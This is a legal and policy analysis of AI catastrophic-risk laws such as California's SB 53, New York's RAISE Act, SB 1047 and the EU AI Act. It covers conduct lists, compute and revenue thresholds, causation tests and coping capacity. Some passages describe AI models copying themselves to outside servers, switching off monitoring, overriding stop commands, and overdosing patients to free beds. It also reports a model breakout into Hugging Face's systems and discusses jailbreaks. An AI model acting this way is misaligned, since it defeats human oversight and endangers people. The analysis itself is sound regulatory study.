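Requiring autonomy makes little sense for safety plans. When a developer tests whether its model can break into a hospital's computer systems, it is measuring an ability, which is the same whether or not a hacker would supervise the attack. Legislators did have a sensible reason for the requirement. Criminals also use email and search engines, and nobody expects the companies that run them to answer for every fraud.

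The four crimes raise a different problem because each depends on the offender's state of mind. Murder in California requires malice, which includes knowingly disregarding a danger to life, and theft normally requires an intent to keep the property. The test in these laws is what crime a human would have committed by doing the same thing. This avoids the question of whether a model has intentions, but someone still has to decide what the hypothetical human knew and intended.

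For example, a model that runs a hospital's drug dispensers without supervision might give 60 patients a fatal dose in one night. If it confused milligrams with micrograms, a human who did the same would be guilty of involuntary manslaughter at most, which isn't on the list. If it had been told to shorten waiting times and gave the overdoses to free up beds, a human who did the same would be guilty of murder. The pharmacy records would be the same in both cases, so investigators would need other evidence of intent. They could look at the reasoning that many models write out before they act, though it isn't always an accurate account of why a model did something. Otherwise they would have to infer intent from the pattern of behavior, as juries do with human defendants.

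The list of four crimes also leaves out arson, kidnapping and sabotage, so a model that used drones to burn down $2 billion of empty warehouses might have committed none of the listed crimes. If it had hacked into the drones, the fire could still count as harm from a cyberattack.

### Evading control

The control clause is the broadest, because it requires neither a weapon nor a crime. A model would probably qualify if it copied itself to an outside server, switched off the software that monitors it, or found a way to keep working after its user ordered it to stop. The resulting harm can be accidental. If a model managing railway signals got around an operator's stop command to keep the trains on time, and two trains collided, the crash could count. If the model kept running only because the stop button was broken, the crash probably could not count, because "evading" suggests that the model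 did something to escape control.

"Developer or user" is hard to apply when the two want different things, as when a user "jailbreaks" a model by wording a request so that the model breaks its developer's rules. Courts would probably conclude that the user evaded the developer's control and the model complied. If they instead treated a jailbreak as evasion by the model, most human-directed attacks would count, since a great many would start with one, and the autonomy requirement in the crime clause would exclude very little. Courts try not to read one part of a statute in a way that makes another part pointless. Theft of a model's weights is a similar case, since the model itself has evaded nothing.

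A model's evasion of controls does not meet SB 53's reporting threshold if it causes no serious harm. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, California said the event fell below that threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

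### What the list removes

SB 1047 listed similar conduct but added a catch-all for other harms of comparable severity, and the EU's definition of a serious incident doesn't list conduct. The table compares the definitions using hypothetical events, each assumed to involve a model large enough for the law to cover.

| Event | SB 53 and amended RAISE | SB 1047 | EU serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
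| A hacker directs a model step by step to shut down hospitals, and 120 patients die | No | Very probably | Yes |
| A medical tool built on a model miscalculates doses and seriously harms 300 patients | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| A model gives a bomber expert-level help, and the bomb kills 150 people | No | Possibly, under the catch-all | Probably |
| A model acting alone burns $2 billion of empty warehouses | Probably not | Yes | Yes |

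Leaving out the medical tool is defensible, even with 300 victims, because medical regulators already deal with faulty devices and a dosing error is little evidence of whether the model could help with a biological attack. Leaving out the hospital attack and the bomb is much harder to justify. In both cases, a capable model helped someone deliberately hurt many people, which is close to the main kind of harm these laws address.

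The main advantage of a closed list is certainty. A developer can test for each of the three clauses by checking whether its model can guide a novice toward a weapon, attack a network unaided, or escape from a monitored computer, but no one can write a test for "other grave harms". The lack of a test was a bigger drawback under SB 1047, which could have made releasing a model unlawful, than it would be in a law that mostly requires plans and reports.

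Lists can also become outdated. In November 2026 a state report recommended giving California the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsom had signed SB 53 less than fourteen months earlier, and recursive self-improvement is not on its list. The idea was already known, since the mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965. But it fits poorly into a definition based on an incident, because designing a successor does not itself hurt anyone. Any harm would come later, and it would count only if the successor did one of the three listed things.

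The EU's approach seems better for safety plans. It combines an open definition of systemic risk with a short list, in the Code of Practice, of risks that developers must always consider. A closed list is more suitable where a mistake has serious consequences, such as when officials use the definition to block a model.

### Information that is already public

Both laws exclude risk from information a model provides if the public can already find it "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. This is reasonable, because a developer adds very little danger if its model repeats a page from a widely available textbook. A California State Assembly analysis lists this exclusion among the changes legislators made to SB 53 before passing it.

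The exclusion's effect is less clear when a model assembles scattered facts. Suppose the steps for making a pathogen are spread over 30 scientific papers, some of which contradict each other. A model works out which are right and writes a single procedure for the equipment in the user's garage. The better reading is that the exclusion does not protect the developer. The developer could argue that every fact in the procedure was public, but no one had published the procedure itself, and the exclusion depends on the form of the information as well as its content. Excluding assembled facts would also leave the weapons clause with very little to cover, because most of what weapons experts know is in print somewhere.

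The assembled version can also be far more dangerous than its parts. Suppose making the pathogen takes 30 decisions, and a novice with the papers gets each one right 80% of the time. The chance of getting all 30 right is 0.8^30, or about 1 in 800. If the model's help raises the rate to 98% per decision, that chance rises to about 55%. These numbers are invented and real decisions are not independent, but modest help at each step can greatly raise the overall chance of success.

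Some help isn't really information in the exclusion's sense. If a user sends a photograph of a cloudy flask and the model works out what went wrong, no public source could contain that answer in a similar form. By contrast, a translation or light paraphrase of a published recipe is probably excluded. A summary of two or three sources might or might not be.

The phrase "a source other than a foundation model" helps the public because, without it, a developer could defend a dangerous answer by pointing out that a competitor's free model gives the same one. But if someone coaxes a dangerous recipe out of one model and posts it on a forum, it is unclear whether the source is the forum or the model. If it is the forum, that one post could make the exclusion cover the same answer from every other model. Legislators could prevent this by excluding only information that was public before any model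 produced it, although the date might be hard to prove.

### Lawful activity of the federal government

Both laws also exclude risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". If the Air Force used a frontier model to plan a lawful strike that killed 60 people, the risk of those deaths would not count as catastrophic under either law. The Constitution already limits states' power over federal operations, so the exclusion is partly redundant. It also spares developers from describing classified work in their plans.

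The exclusion covers only the federal government, not a state police force, a foreign army or a company acting for itself. It is less clear whether it covers contractors, but a company running a model on the Pentagon's instructions could argue that the activity is the government's.

The exclusion for lawful federal activity may also cover accidents. Suppose a federal laboratory lawfully tests a frontier model, and the model escapes and causes a crash that kills 60 people. On a literal reading, the risk came from lawful federal activity, so the developer's plan did not have to address it. The developer might still have to report the crash, because the exclusions apply to "catastrophic risk", and a loss of control that causes a death is a critical safety incident in its own right.

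### How the laws count training compute

All of this applies only to frontier models, which both laws define as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb for estimating a language model's total is to multiply the number of parameters it uses for each piece of text by the number of pieces of text it is trained on, then multiply by 6. Training a model with 450 billion such parameters on 27 trillion pieces of text would take about 7.3 × 10^25 operations, or 73% of the threshold.

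Developers must also count the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (improving a model by rewarding good answers), so the total grows from one version to the next. If the original run took 0.7 × 10^26 operations and each update adds 0.1 × 10^26, the third update brings the total to exactly 10^26. The model becomes a frontier model with the fourth update, because the total must be "greater than" 10^26.

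The laws are less clear about distillation, in which a smaller model learns from answers produced by a larger one. The smaller model can inherit much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the computing. Neither law mentions the computing used to train the larger model or to produce the answers, so it probably doesn't count. A recital in the EU AI Act does count computing used to generate artificial training data. New York's 2025 text expressly covered models that were distilled from a frontier model and cost more than a set amount, but the 2026 amendments removed that provision.

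### Why most new Claude models probably fall outside

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed on 4 December that the company used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates had typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, an Anthropic employee then clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. The figure therefore includes the later stages that SB 53 counts. Unless distillation changes the totals, most of the Claude models released in 2026 are not frontier models under California or New York law.

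Anthropic is probably still covered. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the post, guessed that the company's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10^26 operations to train, while Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 took fewer. (The figures of 450 billion parameters and 27 trillion pieces of text come from his estimates for the Opus 4 series.) But the duties apply to each model separately. If a model below the limit gave the railway poisoner expert help and 55 people were seriously injured, the event would fall outside the definition and Anthropic would not have to report it. SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models.

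The gap will probably grow as developers learn to train models more efficiently. Nesov supposed that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods need about a third as many. Training an equally capable model would then take about 10^26 operations, right at the limit, and any further progress would bring it below. Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned of this soon after SB 53 passed, when outside analysts thought that only a few models exceeded the limit. It gave DeepSeek's model as an example of a risky one below the limit. A U.S. government testing center had found the Chinese company's models far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar ones from OpenAI and Anthropic.

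### The revenue limit

Only "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must write a safety plan. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still report critical safety incidents and publish a short transparency report with each release.

Revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. A startup with $5 billion from investors and nothing yet to sell could train one of the most capable models in the world. Its lack of revenue would exempt it from having to plan for a catastrophe, though it would still have to report one. New York penalizes only large developers for failing to report, and its law exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI.

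The laws generally don't cover companies that build products on someone else's model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 53 and RAISE place duties only on model developers, whereas SB 1047 also placed them on companies that provide computing power and on auditors. A firm that downloads a frontier model and adjusts it slightly probably doesn't become a frontier developer, because the definition depends on how much computing the firm itself has used.

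### Where to draw the line instead

Lowering the limit to 10^25 operations would cover many more models. The EU already presumes that a model trained with more than that has systemic risk, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed that level by the end of 2028. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November 2026 that a proposed limit of 10^25 would burden smaller developers and help richer competitors, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The article puts leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed limit. Kaplan's disclosure came four days later, and for most of Anthropic's 2026 models the gap is less than a factor of ten. The revenue limit also answers much of Sacks's objection,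 since small developers would mostly have to publish a short document and report disasters.

A lower limit would still go out of date. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends that regulators use compute only to pick out models for closer scrutiny, update the threshold, and combine it with other measures. California's legislators made updating slow. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, they dropped a power that would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covers, leaving only yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology.

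The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists what the department must consider, and two of the criteria conflict. Developers should be able to tell in advance whether the law will cover a model. This favors counting the operations used in training, which a company can estimate before it starts. Outsiders should also be able to verify whether a model is covered, but operation counts are hard for them to check, and they misjudged Anthropic's totals until the company corrected them. Outsiders can more easily repeat tests of what a model can do, but those tests require a finished model. The department could recommend covering a model if it either exceeds the compute limit or shows dangerous capabilities in testing.

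## Causation, and AI involvement in ordinary disasters

A frontier model can give expert help with a weapon and still have nothing to do with the harm that follows. Suppose a man asks a model how to make a nerve agent, gets a good answer, distrusts it, and gasses 55 people using a method he learned in the army. The attack passes the severity threshold and the model did something on the list, but it made no difference to the victims. The causal clause in each law is there to exclude cases like this. Legislators have tried at least five versions, which run roughly from loosest to strictest:

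| Wording | Where it appears | Rough meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "directly or indirectly leads to" | EU AI Act | The harm would not have happened without the AI incident, even if other people's decisions came in between |
| "materially contribute" | SB 53, amended RAISE | The developer's activity played more than a trivial part |
| "caused or materially enabled" | SB 1047, SB 3444 | The model brought about the harm or made it possible |
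| "caused or materially enabled", with a condition for harm by another person | RAISE as introduced, March 2025 | The developer made it "substantially easier or more likely" for that person to do the harm |
| "caused or materially enabled", with three conditions for harm by another person | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | The developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was foreseeable, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm |

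The EU's phrase is the loosest in most cases. Under the European Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems, an incident is causal if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it, and an incident that is only *likely* to be causal also qualifies. In one example, an AI system misreads a scan, and a doctor who relies on it chooses the wrong treatment and harms the patient. The AI system's error still counts as a cause, even though the doctor chose the treatment. The draft excludes harm from users' own unexpected errors, such as a doctor loading the wrong patient's scan. When someone dies, companies cannot wait for proof of a causal link, because a reasonable suspicion is enough to trigger the reporting deadline, according to act legal.

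Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act defines "materially contribute". British courts have used a similar phrase since 1956, when the House of Lords decided the case of a foundry worker who had breathed silica dust from two sources, only one of which was his employer's fault. He could not prove that he would have stayed healthy without the dust that was his employer's fault, but he won because its share of the total was more than negligible. The decision does not bind American judges, but "more than negligible" is a natural reading of "materially".

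The clause also leaves open what the developer must contribute to. Suppose a terrorist's planned gas attack would have killed 40 people, and a frontier model's advice on spreading the gas raised the toll to 60. The model contributed to an attack that killed more than 50 people, but only 20 of them died because of its advice. A court would probably count all 60, since something can contribute to a death that would have happened without it. Counting only the 20 would also be hard, because nobody could identify them.

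Both state laws omit the word "materially" for some reportable incidents. For example, a developer must report a loss of control "causing" death or bodily injury. Both also exclude harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. If a hacker's program broke into a hospital with an ordinary scanning tool and used a frontier model only to write status updates, the attack would not count.

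"Materially enabled" is arguably stricter than "materially contribute", because enabling something means making it possible. The terrorist could have attacked without the advice on spreading gas, so the advice arguably did not enable the attack. "Materially enabled" comes from SB 1047, whose final text appears in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which is favorable to the bill, expected judges to ask whether the attacker could "have just caused the harm anyway".

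An earlier version of SB 1047, from March 2024, applied to harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access" to a covered model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). This was probably the most useful wording for a developer, who could test it by giving the model to one group of people and not to another. The final text did not include it.

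The text of Illinois's SB 3444 uses "caused or materially enabled" in its liability shield, so a developer seeking that protection would have to argue publicly that its own model had caused or enabled the deaths, which few companies would want to do.

New York's legislators made their causation test much stricter between March and June 2025. Under the State Senate's first text, the railway poisoner's attack would very likely have counted, because the model made it easier. The version that passed also required his conduct to be "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of the developer's activities. The developer could have argued that one poisoner among hundreds of millions of users is a foreseeable possibility but hardly a probable one. It could also have argued that no reasonable safeguard would have stopped him, because he used a new jailbreak.

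That defense makes sense in a lawsuit about blame, but it is poorly suited to a definition that also governs incident reports, because officials most need to hear about the attacks that nobody knew how to prevent. A separate rule on failed safeguards might still have required a report. The 2026 amendments replaced all of this with the phrase "materially contribute".

### But-for cause and substantial factor

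Judges will probably interpret these phrases using tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. Its basic test is but-for causation, under which an act caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. If a driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, running the light is a but-for cause of the injury. If the driver's license had also expired, the lapse would not be a but-for cause, because renewing the license would not have prevented the collision.

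The but-for test gives a strange result when two causes are each sufficient. Suppose two careless campers start separate fires, which merge and burn down a house that either fire alone would have destroyed. The house would still have burned if only one of them had started a fire, so under the test neither camper caused the loss.

California handles such cases with the substantial-factor test. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), a standard jury instruction, treats a factor as substantial if a reasonable person would say it helped bring about the harm, unless its part was "remote or trivial". In most cases the factor must also be a but-for cause, but the instruction makes an exception for independent causes that operate at the same time and are each sufficient to cause the harm, so both campers are liable. Even a small factor can be substantial, and the instruction's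 notes quote a court that accepted "a very minor force that does cause harm".

Attackers who can choose between AI models raise a similar problem. If the poisoner got complete instructions from two companies' models and followed both, the exception for the campers would probably cover both companies. More often, an attacker will use one model when he could have used another. The exception does not clearly apply in that case, because the unused model contributed nothing to the attack. The developer of the model he used could argue that the attacker would have gotten the same help from a competitor's model, and if every developer can argue that, no model is ever a but-for cause.

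A contribution test avoids this result because it depends on what the model actually did. Legislators seem to have wanted that, since a developer cannot claim their exclusion for public information by pointing to another foundation model's answers.

Developers will also blame the criminal. In an ordinary negligence case, this rarely works by itself. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a defendant whose negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm remains responsible even if someone else's conduct was one too. The defendant escapes liability if the other person's act was a "superseding cause", but *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* requires the defendant to prove that the act was highly unusual, that the defendant had no reason to expect such an act, and that the harm was of a different kind from what the defendant's own conduct might have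 led to. A developer whose published safety plan discusses nerve agents would have trouble proving any of the three. RAISE as passed was easier on developers, because the attorney general would probably have had to prove that the poisoner's conduct was foreseeable.

The amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's text, provides that nothing in it prevents a large developer from asserting that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. The 2025 version had almost the same clause, and SB 53 has none. Developers could probably make this argument without the clause, which doesn't indicate whether the argument should succeed. The clause might matter most in a dispute over a developer's failure to report deaths from a poisoning, if the developer claimed it had believed the poisoner alone was responsible.

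### How many disasters would involve AI anyway

Causal clauses matter most when AI was in use but did not contribute to the harm. If *R* events a year cross a severity threshold, and someone involved was using AI in a share *s* of them, then *R* × *s* events a year are "AI-involved", even if AI caused none of them.

For large accidents, *s* is probably much higher than the share of individuals who use AI, because many people may be involved. Gallup found in the third quarter of 2025 that 10% of American employees used AI at work every day. But the events before a plane crash may involve pilots, controllers, mechanics and dispatchers. If there are 20 such people, and each has a 10% chance of using AI that day, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. The figure of 20 is an assumption, and colleagues tend to use the same tools, which would lower the result. More people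 probably use AI now than in 2025, which would raise it.

The table applies both percentages to real counts of events. The results are only illustrative, because nobody seems to have measured *s* for disasters.

| Type of event | Events a year (*R*) | AI-involved if *s* is 10% | AI-involved if *s* is 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-made American disasters with more than 50 deaths | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.3 |
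| Airliner disasters worldwide with more than 50 deaths | 1.43 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| American weather disasters costing at least $1 billion | 23 | 2.3 | 20 |
| Fatal workplace accidents in the EU | About 3,300 | 330 | 2,900 |

The last row uses Eurostat's figures and is included because the EU's definition starts at one death. The lower percentage is the better guess for these accidents because they usually involve fewer people, but even that gives 330 deaths a year in accidents with some background involvement of AI.

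Cyberattacks allow a more direct estimate of *s*. IBM's 2026 study of data breaches classed one in four malicious breaches as AI-enabled. On a broad count of losses, four hacks in 2024 and 2025 cost more than $1 billion each, an average of two a year. If a quarter of hacks this large are AI-enabled, there will be one AI-enabled hack of this size every two years on average, though the hackers may have used AI only to polish their emails.

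A contribution test removes most of these events. The American weather disasters and human-made disasters in the table total about 23.4 a year, of which 20.6 are AI-involved at the higher percentage. If AI made more than a trivial difference in one of every 20 of these, perhaps because a county's AI system sent evacuation warnings to the wrong neighborhoods, about one event a year would remain. If a frontier model did something on SB 53's list in one of every 50 of those, the rate would fall to 0.02 events a year, or one every 50 years. Both fractions are invented, but the order of magnitude seems reasonable, because almost no ordinary disaster involves a weapon of mass destruction, a crime by an unsupervised model or a model that has escaped control.

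The conduct list is also much quicker to apply. Investigators might need a year to decide whether misdirected warnings materially contributed to 60 deaths in a flood, but only a minute to see that nobody was making a nerve agent. An official applying SB 53 can check the conduct first and skip the causal question in nearly every case, which isn't possible under the EU's definition because it has no conduct list. The EU definition's low severity threshold and loose causal clause therefore make each other's problems worse.

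### When AI causes attacks but no single attack can be blamed on it

Causal tests can also miss harm that AI causes. Suppose a country averages 1.0 mass-casualty attacks a year, rising to 1.5 once capable models are available. Over ten years there are 15 attacks instead of 10, so AI caused five of them. If investigators know nothing else about a particular attack, the chance that AI caused it is one in three.

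In a California civil case, the plaintiff must show that causation is more likely than not. A one-in-three chance does not meet that standard, so a court that considered each attack separately would find that AI caused none of the 15.

The general formula for this chance, often called the attributable fraction, is:

(rate with AI − rate without AI) ÷ rate with AI

It exceeds one half only if AI more than doubles the rate of attacks. The table shows this for a country that would have had 10 attacks in a decade without AI.

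| Attacks in ten years | Extra attacks caused by AI | Chance that any one attack is an extra one | Attacks a court would attribute to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 17% | 0 |
| 15 | 5 | 33% | 0 |
| 19 | 9 | 47% | 0 |
| 21 | 11 | 52% | 21 |
| 30 | 20 | 67% | 30 |

The rule can undercount or overcount the attacks caused by AI. With 19 attacks, it excludes all nine that AI caused, and with 21, it includes 10 that would have happened without AI.

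Courts have faced the same problem with drugs and chemicals. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1995), families blamed birth defects on Bendectin, a morning sickness drug. The Ninth Circuit required them to show that the drug had more than doubled the risk, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1995). Insurers in some countries use a similar rule to decide whether a cancer is work-related, as *Methods to recognize work-related cancer in workplaces, the general population* describes.

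The same arithmetic applies to car crashes. In an example from *Principles and Methods for Evidence-Based Quantification of the Effect of Seat Belt*, 15% of people without seat belts are injured in a certain type of crash, compared with 10% of people with them. The ratio is 1.5, as with the attacks, so an expert cannot testify that a belt would more likely than not have prevented a particular victim's injury. For smoking, the ratio is much higher. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) cites studies from the 1950s in which people who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of nonsmokers. The attributable fraction is therefore about 90%, well above the 50% needed to show that smoking more likely than not caused a particular death.

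Green and colleagues distinguish general causation (whether something can cause a disease) from specific causation (whether it caused one person's disease). Studies of groups address general causation, and Green and colleagues think using them to decide an individual case goes beyond the limits of epidemiology. A safety plan requires only general causation, because the definition of catastrophic risk concerns future events. A developer that expects its model to raise the number of attacks by half should plan for them, even if no court could later tell which attacks were the extra ones. The doubling rule would do the most damage in incident reports and lawsuits, because they concern a particular attack.

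The one-in-three figure is also only a minimum. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* warns against confusing the share of extra cases with the probability of causation, because courts also treat something as a cause if it made the harm happen sooner. Suppose one terrorist group carries out all the attacks, and a model cuts its preparation time from 12 months to 8. The rate rises from 1.0 to 1.5 attacks a year, so the attributable fraction is still a third, but the model sped up every attack. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean smoking case, therefore concludes that a ratio below 2 does not settle whether causation is more likely than not, which has to be decided on other evidence.

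Knowing which attackers used AI can change the answer. Suppose records show that only six of the 15 did. If models affected nobody else, the five extra attacks must be among those six, and the chance that AI caused each one rises from 33% to 83%. A court would then attribute all six to AI and be wrong about only one.

Without such records, it would be hard even to show that attacks had become more common. If the true rate were still 1.0 a year, chance alone would produce 15 or more attacks in a decade about 8% of the time.

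California has a more lenient rule for asbestos, because medical science cannot determine which company's fibers caused a tumor. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 435. Causation for Asbestos-Related Cancer Claims*, a victim can win by showing that exposure was a substantial factor contributing to the *risk* of cancer. Legislators could adopt this approach for incident reports by requiring a developer to report an attack if its model substantially raised the risk of that attack. A needless report does little harm, but the same rule would be harsh as a basis for liability, since developers could have to pay for all 15 attacks when their models caused five.

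The existing reporting deadlines only partly address uncertainty about causation. New York's 72 hours can start once a developer has facts that support a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred, which probably requires less than proof in court. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. A developer could claim that it has discovered nothing until someone establishes the cause, and by then the evidence may have disappeared.

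### Evidence that could settle the cause

The best evidence is usually the attacker's conversations with the model, which can show whether he used it, what information it gave him and whether he followed its advice. His search history is almost as important. If he spent three months failing to make a nerve agent with the help of web searches, then succeeded two weeks after he started using the model, that is much stronger evidence that the model helped than any statistic about attacks in general. If he has a doctorate in chemistry and used the model only to convert units, its contribution was probably trivial.

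The developer normally has a record of the attacker's conversations with the model, and the police may have the attacker's phone and computer. Either record can be incomplete. As of 2025, OpenAI by default kept logs from software that connects to its models for no more than 30 days, so logs from the early stages of a long plot could be deleted before anyone was hurt. If the attacker downloaded a model and ran it on his own computer, its developer has no logs.

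SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to ensure that people could reliably attribute a model's actions, and any resulting critical harms, to the model. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act dropped this duty, and neither requires developers to keep usage logs. The EU's draft guidance is stricter for high-risk systems. After a serious incident, a provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect the investigation before telling the authorities. The draft's examples of such alterations include changing log files, overwriting training data and disabling monitoring tools.

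No one can tell from logs alone what the attacker would have managed without the model. Developers and researchers can estimate this by having some novices attempt a task with a model and others attempt it without one. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran such a trial, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks similar to those needed to make a virus. About 5% of the group with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the group with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

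If an attack's chance of success rose by the same factor of 1.4, the attributable fraction would be 29%, too low for a court to find causation, but at the top of the range it would be 62%. The trial therefore could not have settled a lawsuit even about the models it tested, and today's models are considerably stronger. It also measured novices in general, but a court would need to know about one attacker, who might be more skilled or more persistent.

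The result of a trial also depends on what the comparison group can use. A model may seem indispensable compared with no help, but only somewhat useful compared with a web search. Web search is the fairer comparison under SB 53, because the law's exclusion for public information applies when the information is available from a source other than a foundation model.

Comparing each model with the previous one would be a mistake. If each release made success 10% more likely than the one before, eight releases would more than double the chance of success, but a developer could call each increase immaterial.

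Developers run many of these tests themselves, and outsiders may not get enough detail to check them. SB 1047 and RAISE as passed would have required developers to keep test records for as long as the model was in use plus five years, in enough detail for someone else to repeat the tests. SB 53, in AGORA's copy, only requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. An incident report needs little more than the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Both states exempt these reports from public records laws, so outside researchers will have to rely on anonymized annual totals to judge whether attacks involving AI are becoming more common.

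Keeping the reports confidential makes sense, because a detailed account of how someone got a model to help with a nerve agent could help the next attacker. But investigators still need the evidence. Legislators could require a developer that suspects a critical safety incident to preserve the relevant conversations, its test records and a working copy of the model until the state finishes investigating.

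## Harm measured against a community's capacity to cope

An attack that critically injures 40 people falls short of SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Los Angeles has enough surgeons to save most of the victims, but in a farming county with two ambulances and no hospital, many would probably die on the way to help. The total would still be 40, because the law counts deaths and serious injuries alike. An alternative is to measure harm against coping capacity, meaning what a community can absorb with its own hospitals, emergency services and money.

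The OECD proposed this for AI in 2024. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, set out five terms:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AI incident | An AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly harms health, property, communities or the environment, disrupts critical infrastructure, or violates human rights or certain legal protections |
| Serious AI incident | The result is a death or a serious form of one of those harms |
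| AI disaster | A serious AI incident disrupts the functioning of a community or society and "may test or exceed its capacity to cope, using its own resources" |
| AI hazard | An event could plausibly lead to an AI incident |
| Serious AI hazard | An event could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or an AI disaster |

Every AI disaster is also a serious incident, so capacity affects how officials grade an event but not whether it counts. The definition gives no casualty figure and lists no specific conduct. The phrase "may test" is very loose, since an ordinary flu season tests the capacity of most hospitals. The requirement that the event disrupt a community's functioning excludes more events.

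The OECD's definitions are not binding, and the paper leaves each jurisdiction to decide what "serious" means. The EU AI Act and the laws of California, New York and Illinois are binding, but none of them tests whether a community can cope with the harm. The AI Act's item on critical infrastructure comes closest, but it depends on whether a disruption is serious and irreversible, not on whether anyone could manage it. EU civil protection law has no such test either. It defines a disaster by its severe impact on people, property or the environment, according to a glossary from Fraunhofer, a German research organization.

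### From disaster relief and emergency medicine

The OECD based its wording on definitions from the Red Cross and the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR). In 2009 the UN defined a disaster as a serious disruption that *exceeds* a community's ability to cope using its own resources. The current definition, in UNDRR's *Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction*, dates from 2017. It covers serious disruption "at any scale" and lists capacity among the conditions that contribute to a disaster, but it no longer requires the disruption to exceed the community's ability to cope. Instead, a note describes effects that "may test or exceed" that ability. The OECD made the effect on a community's ability to cope a requirement again but kept the note's looser verbs, which is probably why "may test" reads oddly in a definition.

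Emergency medicine has a similar concept. The World Health Organization's *Mass Casualty Management Systems* (2007) defines a mass-casualty incident as an event that produces more patients at one time than local resources can manage using routine procedures. A bus crash that injures tens of people in a small rural community would qualify. *Learning Mass Casualty Triage via Role-Play Simulation* states that the number of patients does not define such an incident.

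This makes sense for doctors because their work changes once they run out of capacity. They stop trying to do their best for each patient and start choosing whom to treat first to save the most lives. A threshold of more than 50 victims doesn't mark any comparable change.

However, incidents defined this way are hard to count. *An epidemiological approach to mass casualty incidents in the Principality of Asturias* describes the lack of an accepted numerical definition as one of the greatest difficulties in studying them, so researchers often choose their own number. A study of Rwanda, *Systematic media review*, used three injuries, on the expectation that even three might strain a Rwandan health facility. The disaster database EM-DAT also uses a number. Its *General Definitions and Concepts* defines a disaster as an event that "overwhelms local capacity", but its staff can include an event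 solely because ten people died.

### Forty patients in two California counties

Shortly before Glenn County's only hospital closed in October 2025, CalMatters (2025) reported that the northern California county had 28,000 people and two ambulances. The hospital figures for Los Angeles County come from the Los Angeles County EMS Agency (2025).

| | Glenn County | Los Angeles County |
|---|---|---|
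| Population | 28,000 | About 10 million |
| Hospitals that receive 911 patients | 0 | 69 |
| Trauma centers | 0 | 15 |
| 40 patients as a share of the population | 1 in 700 | 1 in 250,000 |

The drive from Glenn County to an emergency room takes at least 40 minutes. If each ambulance carried one critical patient at a time, the last patient would reach a hospital about 26 hours after the first set out. Anyone else in the county who had a heart attack that day would also have to wait. Helicopters and crews from other counties would greatly shorten the delay, but a county that needs them has exceeded its own capacity.

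In Los Angeles, ambulances took 18,551 major trauma victims directly to trauma centers in the year to June 2019, according to the Los Angeles County Department of Health Services' *Emergency Medical Services Plan Annual Update 2020* (2020). That is about 51 a day, so 40 more is fewer than arrive on an average day, but the 51 don't all arrive at once. Forty patients spread evenly over 15 trauma centers is nearly three each, and some hospitals would struggle with that. *Hospital Resource Planning for Mass Casualty Incidents* (Staribacher, Rauner and Niessner, 2023) simulated a 450-bed hospital in Vienna and found that it could treat only about three severely injured people in time, although its disaster plan assigned it five.

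Sending all 40 to one place would probably kill some of them. *A method for detailed determination of hospital surge capacity* (Lennquist Montán, Örtenwall and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of three Swedish hospitals, two with more than 1,000 beds. In every test, the first wave of ambulances brought more severely injured patients than the emergency department could handle.

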